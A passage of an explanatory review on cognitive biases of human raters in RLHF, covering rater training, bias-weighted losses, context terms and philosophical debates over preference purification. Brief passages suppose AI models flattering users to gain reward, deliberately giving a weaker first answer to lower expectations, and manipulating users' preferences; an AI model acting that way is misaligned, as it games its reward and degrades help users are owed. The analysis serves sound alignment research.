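| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
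| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked well, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which the developer is trying to find out. Training people is more practical. The training carried over to a new game when it taught total reward but not when it taught regret, possibly because regret is tiring to calculate. People trained on regret rated their difficulty focusing at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for the others. The control group for regret also followed the regret rule fairly often, which left less room for improvement.

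Rewording the question moved choices towards total reward by about ten points but didn't move them towards regret. In both cases, the reward functions learned from answers to the reworded questions were still better than the control group's.

A follow-up experiment gave a less consistent result. It added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. One question again targeted regret, and another ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") targeted the outcome people could expect after the clip. Neither question significantly shifted choices towards its target. The question about where to start still led to a better learned reward. The regret question improved the learned reward with larger datasets, but with smaller ones it made no difference or made the reward worse.

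The evidence for training and rewording is weaker than its p-values suggest. The statistical tests treat several hundred choices as independent, although each person made about 50 of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced people who failed a check of understanding and attention. In the first training experiment, this check removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

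The general approach might help with ordinary chatbot comparisons, though these particular questions wouldn't, because both rules lead to the same choice there. A developer could tell raters to judge each answer by what the user needs, regardless of what they have just read, and let them practise with feedback. Nobody seems to have tested whether this weakens reference dependence. It would also lengthen the sessions, which took about twice as long with training.

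Raters can follow a rule without agreeing with it. People trained on total reward rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those trained on regret. Training raters could therefore give a developer choices that fit the formula better but reflect the raters' own opinions less well.

### Giving suspect judgments less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the rating task alone and change the training. They give each judgment its own rationality weight w in the preference loss:

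loss = −log σ(w × (r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

A language model acts as a judge and estimates the chance D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The weight is then

w = logistic(k(θ − D))

where the logistic function is the same as σ. The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.05.

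Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the correct one. With w fixed at 1, the reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. Lowering w for everyone widens the gap, to 2.2 points at w = 0.5, because it then takes larger score differences to explain the same choices. But if the judge gives D = 0.8 to the three biased choices and D = 0.2 to the correct one, the correct answer is about 2.5 points ahead.

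Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on Malberg and colleagues' cognitive bias benchmark, leaving out its questions on stereotyping. They reduced each question to two options, a correct one and a biased one. For every training question, they created one record that marked the correct option as preferred and three that marked the biased one. They then trained a reward model and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small open model.

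Mistral chose the correct option on 42.4% of test questions before this training, 67.6% after training with adjusted weights, and 1.8% after training with the standard fixed weight of 1. Other fixed weights and random weights gave similarly poor results. The model trained with adjusted weights scored about the same as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so it doesn't seem to have lost other abilities.

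The advantage depends on how many labels are biased:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct with a fixed weight | Correct with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement also depends on the judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

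### How far the result carries over to real raters

This experiment used no real raters. Three quarters of the labels were wrong by design, so a reward model that learned them well was bound to prefer wrong answers, and training made the policy choose them almost every time. The 1.8% therefore measures how thoroughly the model learned bad labels. Position and sequence effects in human ratings are far smaller than this.

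The method could do harm when most labels are sound. In the reverse of the earlier example, three raters pick the correct answer and one picks the biased answer. A fixed weight puts the correct answer 1.1 points ahead. If the judge mistakes the correct answer for the biased one, the biased answer ends up 2.5 points ahead. The judge in the main experiment identified the biased option in 82% of validation pairs, so it would make this mistake in more than one in six. A real reward model also learns from similar questions, which might reduce the effect of these mistakes.

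Horter and colleagues report that poor judging didn't make the trained model worse. But their comparison model answered only 1.8% of questions correctly, so the trained model could hardly have done worse. They also added noise to the judge's estimates and found that the adjusted weights still helped more than they hurt when the judge was right only 57% of the time. In this test they compared only the weights and didn't train new models on them.

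Much of the knowledge in this experiment came from the judge, which told the options apart 82% of the time, more often than the model it helped to train. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases for which the judge's estimates tended to be in the wrong direction, and then reversed its estimates for those biases. In the main experiment they set k to 30 and θ to 0.4, so a choice with D = 0.5 had a weight of only 0.05. This comes close to deleting suspect judgments, and a comparison with plain deletion would show whether the formula adds anything.

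Every question also had a right answer, so spotting the biased choice meant spotting the wrong one. Many choices between chatbot answers have no single right answer. If one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer, either choice can be reasonable, and the judge has no obvious way to tell which one came from a bias.

Most importantly for reference dependence, a judge that reads only the text has no information about the rater's context, such as whether the winning answer was on the right-hand side of the screen or whether the rater had just read five terrible answers. If two raters make the same choice in different contexts, the judge gives both the same D.

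Telling the judge about the context might not be enough. On a second, much smaller set of questions, Horter and colleagues weighted judgments by whether the question invited bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose. The model got 9.4% right, about the same as with a fixed weight (9.9%), while a weight based on the chosen answer gave 54.6%. This makes sense, because if every choice between the same two answers has equal weight, the answer most raters chose still wins. Lowering the weight of all judgments made late in the day, for example, would reduce the influence of tired raters but wouldn't reveal what they would have chosen when fresh.

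### Fitting the bias as its own term

If the context is on record, the developer can estimate its effect directly. This works in the same way as the position term:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c × x)

Here x describes the context. It could be +1 if the rater had just read an answer like A and −1 if they had just read one like B. The coefficient c measures how strongly the context affects the choice. The developer fits c together with the scores, then trains the policy on r alone.

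In the earlier example of the accurate answer A and the warm answer B, the plain formula put B ahead by 0.3 points, because most of the loss-averse raters' comparisons followed an answer like B. With the extra term, A leads by 1.6 points and c is 3.1. Without loss aversion, A would have led by 1 point. The term therefore gets the order right but overstates the gap, because the pull of a reference point isn't really a constant added to the score difference.

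Unlike a lower weight, this method keeps the information in the shifted judgments. It also needs no judge to decide which answers are biased. But x has to vary independently of the rater's taste, and in a normal conversation it doesn't. People who like warm answers will often have picked a warm answer in the previous turn. The term would then absorb some of their real preference for warmth, and leaving the term out of the reward would remove that preference too. Showing some raters a randomly chosen earlier answer would solve this, though it would make the conversation less natural.

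Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a copy of every comparison with the two clips and the label reversed, which stops a program from learning that the first clip tends to win. This does not replace a position term, because if a rater chose a clip for its position on the screen, the copy still lists that clip as the winner.

Correcting for a feature can make a reward model less accurate if the feature is partly a bias and partly a sign of quality, as answer length is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections for length that Bu and colleagues tested in 2025. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, it failed more than twice as often. According to the paper, suppressing one bias can also push training towards another, because reward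 models rely on several superficial features at once. For example, a language model that can no longer gain reward by writing more might start flattering the user.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

Any correction assumes something about how raters judge, and a correction based on a wrong assumption can do more damage than the effect it was meant to remove. Suppose a developer takes a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 2.25 from the research on gambles, but the raters aren't loss-averse. They prefer A to B by 1 point whether the previous answer was poor at both qualities or was like B.

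The developer's formula predicts that A should do worse after an answer like B, because A is then 2 points less warm than the reference point. Since A did just as well, the formula can fit both results only if warmth is worth nothing. A policy trained on that reward would get no credit for warmth, although these raters value warmth as much as accuracy. Estimating λ from the raters' own judgments would be safer, with enough different pairs to separate λ from how much the raters value each quality.

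In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied such mistakes using simulated people, because nobody can check inferred rewards against a real person's true rewards. The simulated people had various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and made decisions in small artificial worlds. A program then tried to infer their rewards from their behaviour.

When the program treated a biased person as careless, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. A program that assumes occasional random slips infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the bigger one. In many cases, the program did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, than when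 it assumed carelessness.

A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers behaved in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed, but short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake. A program used the drivers' behavior to infer which of four possible sets of preferences they had. It typically gave the true set a probability of 50% for the most short-sighted drivers and 25%, no better than chance, for the far-sighted ones.

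In the randomly generated worlds, every kind of bias except loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. Modelling loss aversion correctly might still undo the damage it does, but developers shouldn't expect to learn more than they would from perfectly rational people. Chan and colleagues also kept the reference point fixed at a reward of zero, so they didn't test the harder case in which it moves from one judgment to the next.

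Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the rater can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof relies on a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

The hopeful result applies when behaviour responds smoothly to rewards and points clearly towards one set of them. It then limits the average error:

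average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between assumed and real behaviour

Here c measures how clearly behaviour points to one reward, and is unrelated to the context term above. The divergence is the KL divergence averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving this average halves the limit on the error, so even a partial improvement to the model is worthwhile.

Under the condition, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should never switch to vanilla because chocolate became more rewarding. A moving reference point could break this rule for approvals. If people came to value warmth more, a fairly warm answer might win more approval at first, then lose it once people expected every answer to be warm.

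Hong and colleagues also tested this on people, using a game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played, often crashing because they underestimated gravity, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers moved their assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence for reward models that score text, because the game had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, and the data were actions rather than comparisons.

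A developer can test a model of the rater without knowing the true rewards by fitting it separately to judgments that followed poor answers and judgments that followed good ones, with the earlier answers assigned at random. If the model handles the reference point correctly, the two fits should differ only by chance. The developer who wrongly assumed λ = 2.25 would notice the mistake, because the estimated value of a point of warmth would be 1 when both candidates were warmer than the earlier answer, but only 0.44 when both were less warm.

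## Which effects should training remove, and which should it respect?

Training should remove shifts in ratings that come only from the rating task, such as a preference for an answer because of where it appears on the screen. Developers have more reason to respect shifts that users share, such as disappointment when an answer is worse than the one before it. Rating data alone can't show whether a shift is an error or part of what people want, so developers also have to decide what the ratings are for.

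### The case for removal

One view is that a choice is evidence of the preference a person would hold without distortion. Horter and colleagues, who give suspect judgments less weight in training, openly assume this. They illustrate it with the Linda problem, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people would probably withdraw their answer once they saw why, so a model that copied it wouldn't help anyone.

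Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a quantitative method for correcting people's stated values. Suppose a physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and knows the patient's preferences only from an earlier survey. The patient said that living with a painful condition was exactly as good as an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the condition is worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

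A loss-averse patient might give this answer even if the condition were worth less. Let u be its real value. If the patient takes the condition as the reference point, the operation offers a 90% chance of gaining 1 − u and a 10% chance of losing u. With λ at 2.25, these balance when

0.9 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.1 × u

which gives u = 0.8. This example leaves out the method's other correction, for the way people distort probabilities. In an experiment, the full correction removed the discrepancies between two standard ways of measuring such values.

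The correction can change the treatment. If the operation has an 85% chance of success, a physician who uses the uncorrected value of 0.9 would not operate, but one who uses the corrected value of 0.8 would. The loss-averse patient, if awake, would refuse the operation. Bleichrodt and colleagues can accept this because they keep expected utility as the standard for good decisions. Anyone who thinks losses really matter more than equal gains would object that the physician has overruled the patient.

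They also propose the correction only when nobody can discuss the inconsistencies with the person, but developers can usually still ask their raters about them.

### The case for representation

The disappointment of a user who expected a better answer is real, and a model that serves users should arguably take it into account. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the feeling of gain or loss is part of what an outcome is worth to a person. If losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), an answer worth 60 points in itself is worth 40 to a user who expected 70 and 70 to a user who expected 50. A developer who treats that difference as an error ignores part of how the answer affects users.

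However, counting disappointment can backfire if the model also influences what users expect. Suppose a user expects an answer worth 5 out of 10, and then judges the second answer against the first. The model could give a first answer worth 8, but the best it can do on the second question is 6. With λ at 2.25, the two answers have these total values:

| First answer | Value of the first answer | Value of the second answer | Total |
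|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 6 − 2.25 × 2 = 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Held back to 6 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 13 |

The model gets more total reward by giving a weaker first answer than it could, but only when the loss-aversion coefficient λ is above 2. With a λ of 1.3, the better first answer would still earn more. Training that scores each reply separately doesn't create this incentive, but training on the total for a whole conversation could.

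Expectations can also be too low. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Someone who has only used bad chatbots may be delighted by a mediocre answer, but that is a poor reason to train a model to give mediocre answers. The paper also warns that a system that optimises for a person's current preferences may manipulate that person.

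### Is there a rational self underneath?

Economists call the attempt to recover undistorted preferences "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it relies on the implausible assumption that each of us has a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology.

Some choices are plain mistakes. Many households pay more than they need to for the same energy because they misread complicated tariffs, and it's safe to assume they would rather pay less. But often we have no such standard for deciding which choice is a mistake. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a free snack that they would receive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time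 was the same. The time of day seems a bad reason to choose differently, but that doesn't tell us whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the mistake.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They give him a double, SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take whichever is at the front without making any error in reasoning. He could make himself always choose the same one, but that rule would be arbitrary, so we couldn't learn from it what Joe really prefers.

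Raters face similar choices. In the PRISM data, one person gave the same neutral chatbot reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scores of 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such a reply can seem either balanced or evasive. If both descriptions are fair, neither score has to be wrong.

The philosopher Lukas Beck (2023) defends purification in *The Econ within or the Econ above*. He argues that it doesn't need an inner rational agent if we understand rationality as structural, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. This seems a better foundation, but it may not tell developers which judgment to change. If a rater prefers A to B in one context and B to A in another, changing either judgment would make them fit together.

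### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a developer can't find out what raters really want just by collecting much more data. They split a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. We see only the behaviour, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour.

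For example, suppose a rater always gives a certain answer a 6 after a poor answer and a 4 after an excellent one.

| What the answer is worth to the rater | How the rater turns that into a score | After a poor answer | After an excellent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 both times | Adds 1 after a poor answer and subtracts 1 after an excellent one | 6 | 4 |
| 6 after a poor answer, 4 after an excellent one | Reports it accurately | 6 | 4 |
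| −6 after a poor answer, −4 after an excellent one | Reverses the sign | 6 | 4 |

If the first explanation is true, the developer should remove the shift. If the second is true, the shift is part of what the rater wants. If the third is true, the rater dislikes good answers but gives them high scores. Repeating the experiment would measure the shift more precisely, but no number of repetitions would provide evidence for one explanation over the others.

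Although the third explanation sounds absurd, Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some empty explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. A realistic account of human bias would need a great deal of detail, such as why an anchor affects the price people offer for chocolate more than the price they offer for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are more complex.

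Looking inside the person's reasoning could help. In another of their examples, Alice calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her reasoning would differ between the two cases, though her move is the same. We would still have to know what each step of that reasoning represents.

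People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. One such assumption is that nobody cares which side of the screen an answer was on. Few people would dispute that, but it is much easier to dispute the assumption that nobody cares how good the previous answer was.

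Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. That assumption would explain many biases as reasonable shortcuts, give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer, and rule out a rater who scores everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar idea and expect it to be extremely difficult in practice. The assumption also wouldn't settle the disappointment case, because a rater can be disappointed no matter how long they think.

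### Keeping only what survives every frame

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2007, 2009) propose a rule for ranking options without guessing at a hidden preference. As Infante and colleagues describe it, a person counts as preferring A to B only if they still choose A over B under every change the planner considers irrelevant, such as rearranging a cafeteria counter. The rule leaves all other pairs unranked.

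A loss-averse rater's ranking of the accurate answer A and the warm answer B can flip depending on the previous answer. If we add an answer C that is worse than both in every way, the rule ranks A and B above C but doesn't rank A against B.

An ordinary reward model can't represent this because it gives every answer a single number. Giving A and B the same number doesn't work either. A version of A that is slightly more accurate and just as warm would beat A whatever came before, but it may still lose to B after a warm answer, so it would be unranked against B too. If unranked answers had equal scores, both versions of A would have the same score as B, and so the same score as each other, although one is clearly better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention formats that can leave options unranked, including a range of values for each option or a separate score for each quality.

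A developer could instead leave unranked pairs out of the training data. But when raters are noisy, the rule that a rater must pick the same answer in every frame becomes too strict as the number of frames grows. A rater who picks the better answer 95% of the time, whatever the frame, would pick it in all ten frames only about 60% of the time. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the average choices of many raters.

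Bernheim and Rangel also suggest ignoring choices that people made when they couldn't pay attention or process the information properly. This would allow the rule to rank more pairs. But someone has to decide which conditions are bad enough to justify ignoring a choice and which changes are irrelevant, and the choices don't reveal either.

### What are the raters there to do?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three jobs that raters might be doing. Whether a shift in a rater's judgment is an error depends on which job the rater is doing.

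If raters are an **extension** of the designers, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, and they selected raters partly by agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off of 75%. A shift in a rater's judgment is then an error if the designers wouldn't have made the same judgment, and they can overrule it. But if the designers wrote their own labels after reading an excellent answer, those labels may contain the same shift, and checking raters against them would not reveal it.

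Designers use ratings as evidence of either a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. A shift in judgments about a dose is always an error, because the right dose doesn't depend on what the rater has just read, but a shift in judgments about a joke's offensiveness may be accurate if most people in the community would react the same way.

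On the **authority** view, raters, like a legislature, decide how the model should behave, and their decision counts even if the designers disagree. Coyne thinks a group of raters can have this authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decision. The decision then can't be wrong by any outside standard. But if close decisions depend on which answer was on the right, whoever arranged the screen has partly made them. So even a panel with full authority needs protection from position effects.

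Coyne recommends handling different qualities in separate jobs. Designers could set the tone, experts could check the facts, and a representative panel could decide how the model handles political controversies. A developer could then respect a shift in judgments of one quality and remove the same shift in judgments of another.

Raters also need to know whose standards to apply. InstructGPT's instructions asked them to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could judge by company policy, their own views or community standards. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters often disagree. It could also make a single rater look inconsistent if they apply company policy to one answer and their own taste to the next.

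Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences shouldn't be the target of alignment at all. On their view, a rater who prefers the more helpful answer gives evidence about what counts as good help. The model should follow standards for a good assistant that everyone affected could agree on. Such an assistant would respect a person's deeper values, sometimes over their immediate requests, and would admit when two options are hard to compare. A shift is then an error if it leads away from those standards. This is a sensible view of ratings, but it doesn't yet decide hard cases, and they acknowledge that society will have to work out what the standards are.

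### Do users share the reference point?

Developers can often make progress by asking whether the people who will use the model have the same reference point as the raters.

| Reference point | Do users have it? | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
| The other candidate on the screen | Usually not, because they see one answer | Use the comparison to find faults, but don't reward differences that users wouldn't notice |
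| The previous answer in the conversation | Yes | Consider keeping the shift |
| Earlier items in the rater's queue | No | Remove the shift |
| Expectations from past use | Yes, but possibly higher or lower than the raters' | Choose raters whose experience is similar to the users' |

The last row matters because professional raters may read more chatbot answers in a week than most users do in a year. Even if their disappointment is real, it may not predict how a newcomer would feel.

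### Would raters stand by the shift?

A developer can also show raters their scores and ask whether they stand by them. Suppose a rater gave the same answer a 5 after a poor answer and a 4 after an excellent one. If the earlier answers came from unrelated conversations, the rater would probably want to give the same score both times. But the rater might keep both scores if all the answers came from one conversation, and explain the 4 by saying that the assistant had just shown it could do better.

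Raters may share a reference point with users and still not stand by its effect on their ratings. A user who believes something false may be disappointed by a correction, and a rater with the same belief may mark it down. Both are really disappointed, but few people would stand by that rating after learning that the correction was right, so training should not reward the model for agreeing with the false belief. Raters may also stand by a choice that depends on a reference point users don't share. For example, a rater may happily defend choosing a list because it has two extra tips, even though no user would have missed them.

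People can decide that a choice was mistaken and still find it attractive. Leonard Savage, who developed one of the standard theories of rational choice, found that his own answers to two gambling problems violated his theory. After rewriting the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, he decided that his first answers had been inconsistent, though he admitted that they still attracted him. A model trained on the answers that attracted Savage would therefore differ from one trained on the answers he endorsed.

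But whether people endorse a judgment depends on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which gambles were rational after the experimenters argued for one side. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer talked most of the students out of their reversals, and some of Wu's raters defended choices they had never made. It would be safer to show raters both of their judgments at once, in random order, with an option to keep both, and not tell them which one the developer prefers.

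### Three cases

Here is how the views would treat three of the shifts. Some of these answers are inferences, since most of the theories come from economics and don't cover raters.

| View | An answer wins because of its screen position | An answer scores lower after a better previous answer | A harm rating changes with the wording of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Remove | Remove, because the answer itself is no worse | Remove, once someone has decided which rating is right |
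| Representation | Nothing to keep if users see one answer | Keep | Nothing to keep, because the danger is the same |
| Every frame | Keep only winners that still win after a swap | Keep only rankings that hold after any previous answer | Keep only rankings that hold under both wordings |
| Extension | Remove | Do what the designers would do on reflection | Follow the designers' policy |
| Evidence | Remove | Remove if measuring quality, keep if measuring satisfaction | Remove, and ask people who understand the danger |
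| Authority | Remove, so that the layout doesn't decide | Keep if the panel stands by it | Show the panel both wordings and let it decide |
| Standards for a good assistant | Remove | Depends on whether good help includes meeting expectations | Judge by the harm to others |

**Screen position.** The views agree here, but for different reasons. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is better and picks the one on the right may be as blameless as SuperReasoner with his cake. Training should still remove the effect because a user who sees one answer has no left or right. Even if a product shows several answers side by side, the layout causes the preference, not the text. If raters split almost evenly on a pair once both orders count equally, the developer can treat it as a tie.

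Disappointment can lower a rating. Suppose a chatbot gives a user a recipe with clear steps and timings, then a second recipe without timings. The user gives the second recipe a 4, but would have given it a 5 if the first had been poor. We could describe this as one answer with two possible scores, or we could treat a recipe and a recipe that follows a better one as different things. Infante and colleagues use an argument from the economist Michael Bacharach to show that the theory of choice can't determine which description is right. In their example, Joe's choice depends on whether a cake is at the front or the back. His choices look inconsistent only to someone who has already decided that "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" are the same thing.

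The developer should probably keep the shift if the reward model can see the earlier recipe. If it can't, the developer should remove the shift, or the reward model will wrongly learn that the second recipe is worse for everybody. The developer should also score the first recipe on its own merits, so that the language model isn't rewarded for making it worse than it could be.

**Harm ratings.** One PluriHarms rater scored two nuclear reactor requests 100 and 0. The case for respecting such a shift is weak, because the people most at risk are neither the rater nor the user. If the two requests are equally dangerous, averaging the scores to 50 may not help, since 50 could be wrong for both. Someone who understands reactors should rate them. A representative panel could still decide how much risk the public should accept.

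Rewording the rater's question is different because it can change what the question means. Coyne gives examples such as "Is this harmful given what you know?", "Would the community find this offensive?" and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" A rater could answer no to the first and yes to the third without contradiction, for example if they think an answer is harmless but illegal. The developer should check that both questions mean the same thing before treating a difference in answers as a framing effect.

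The way a developer combines harm ratings also affects how much a framing effect can distort the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people disagree strongly about harm, it may sometimes be right to follow the person who objects most. This protects minorities whose concerns an average would hide, but it makes the result depend on a single rating. If four raters give a request 10 and a change in wording moves the fifth rating from 10 to 100, the average rises from 10 to 28, while the highest rises from 10 to 100. A developer who uses this rule should therefore ask the person who objects most again, in different words, before acting on the rating.
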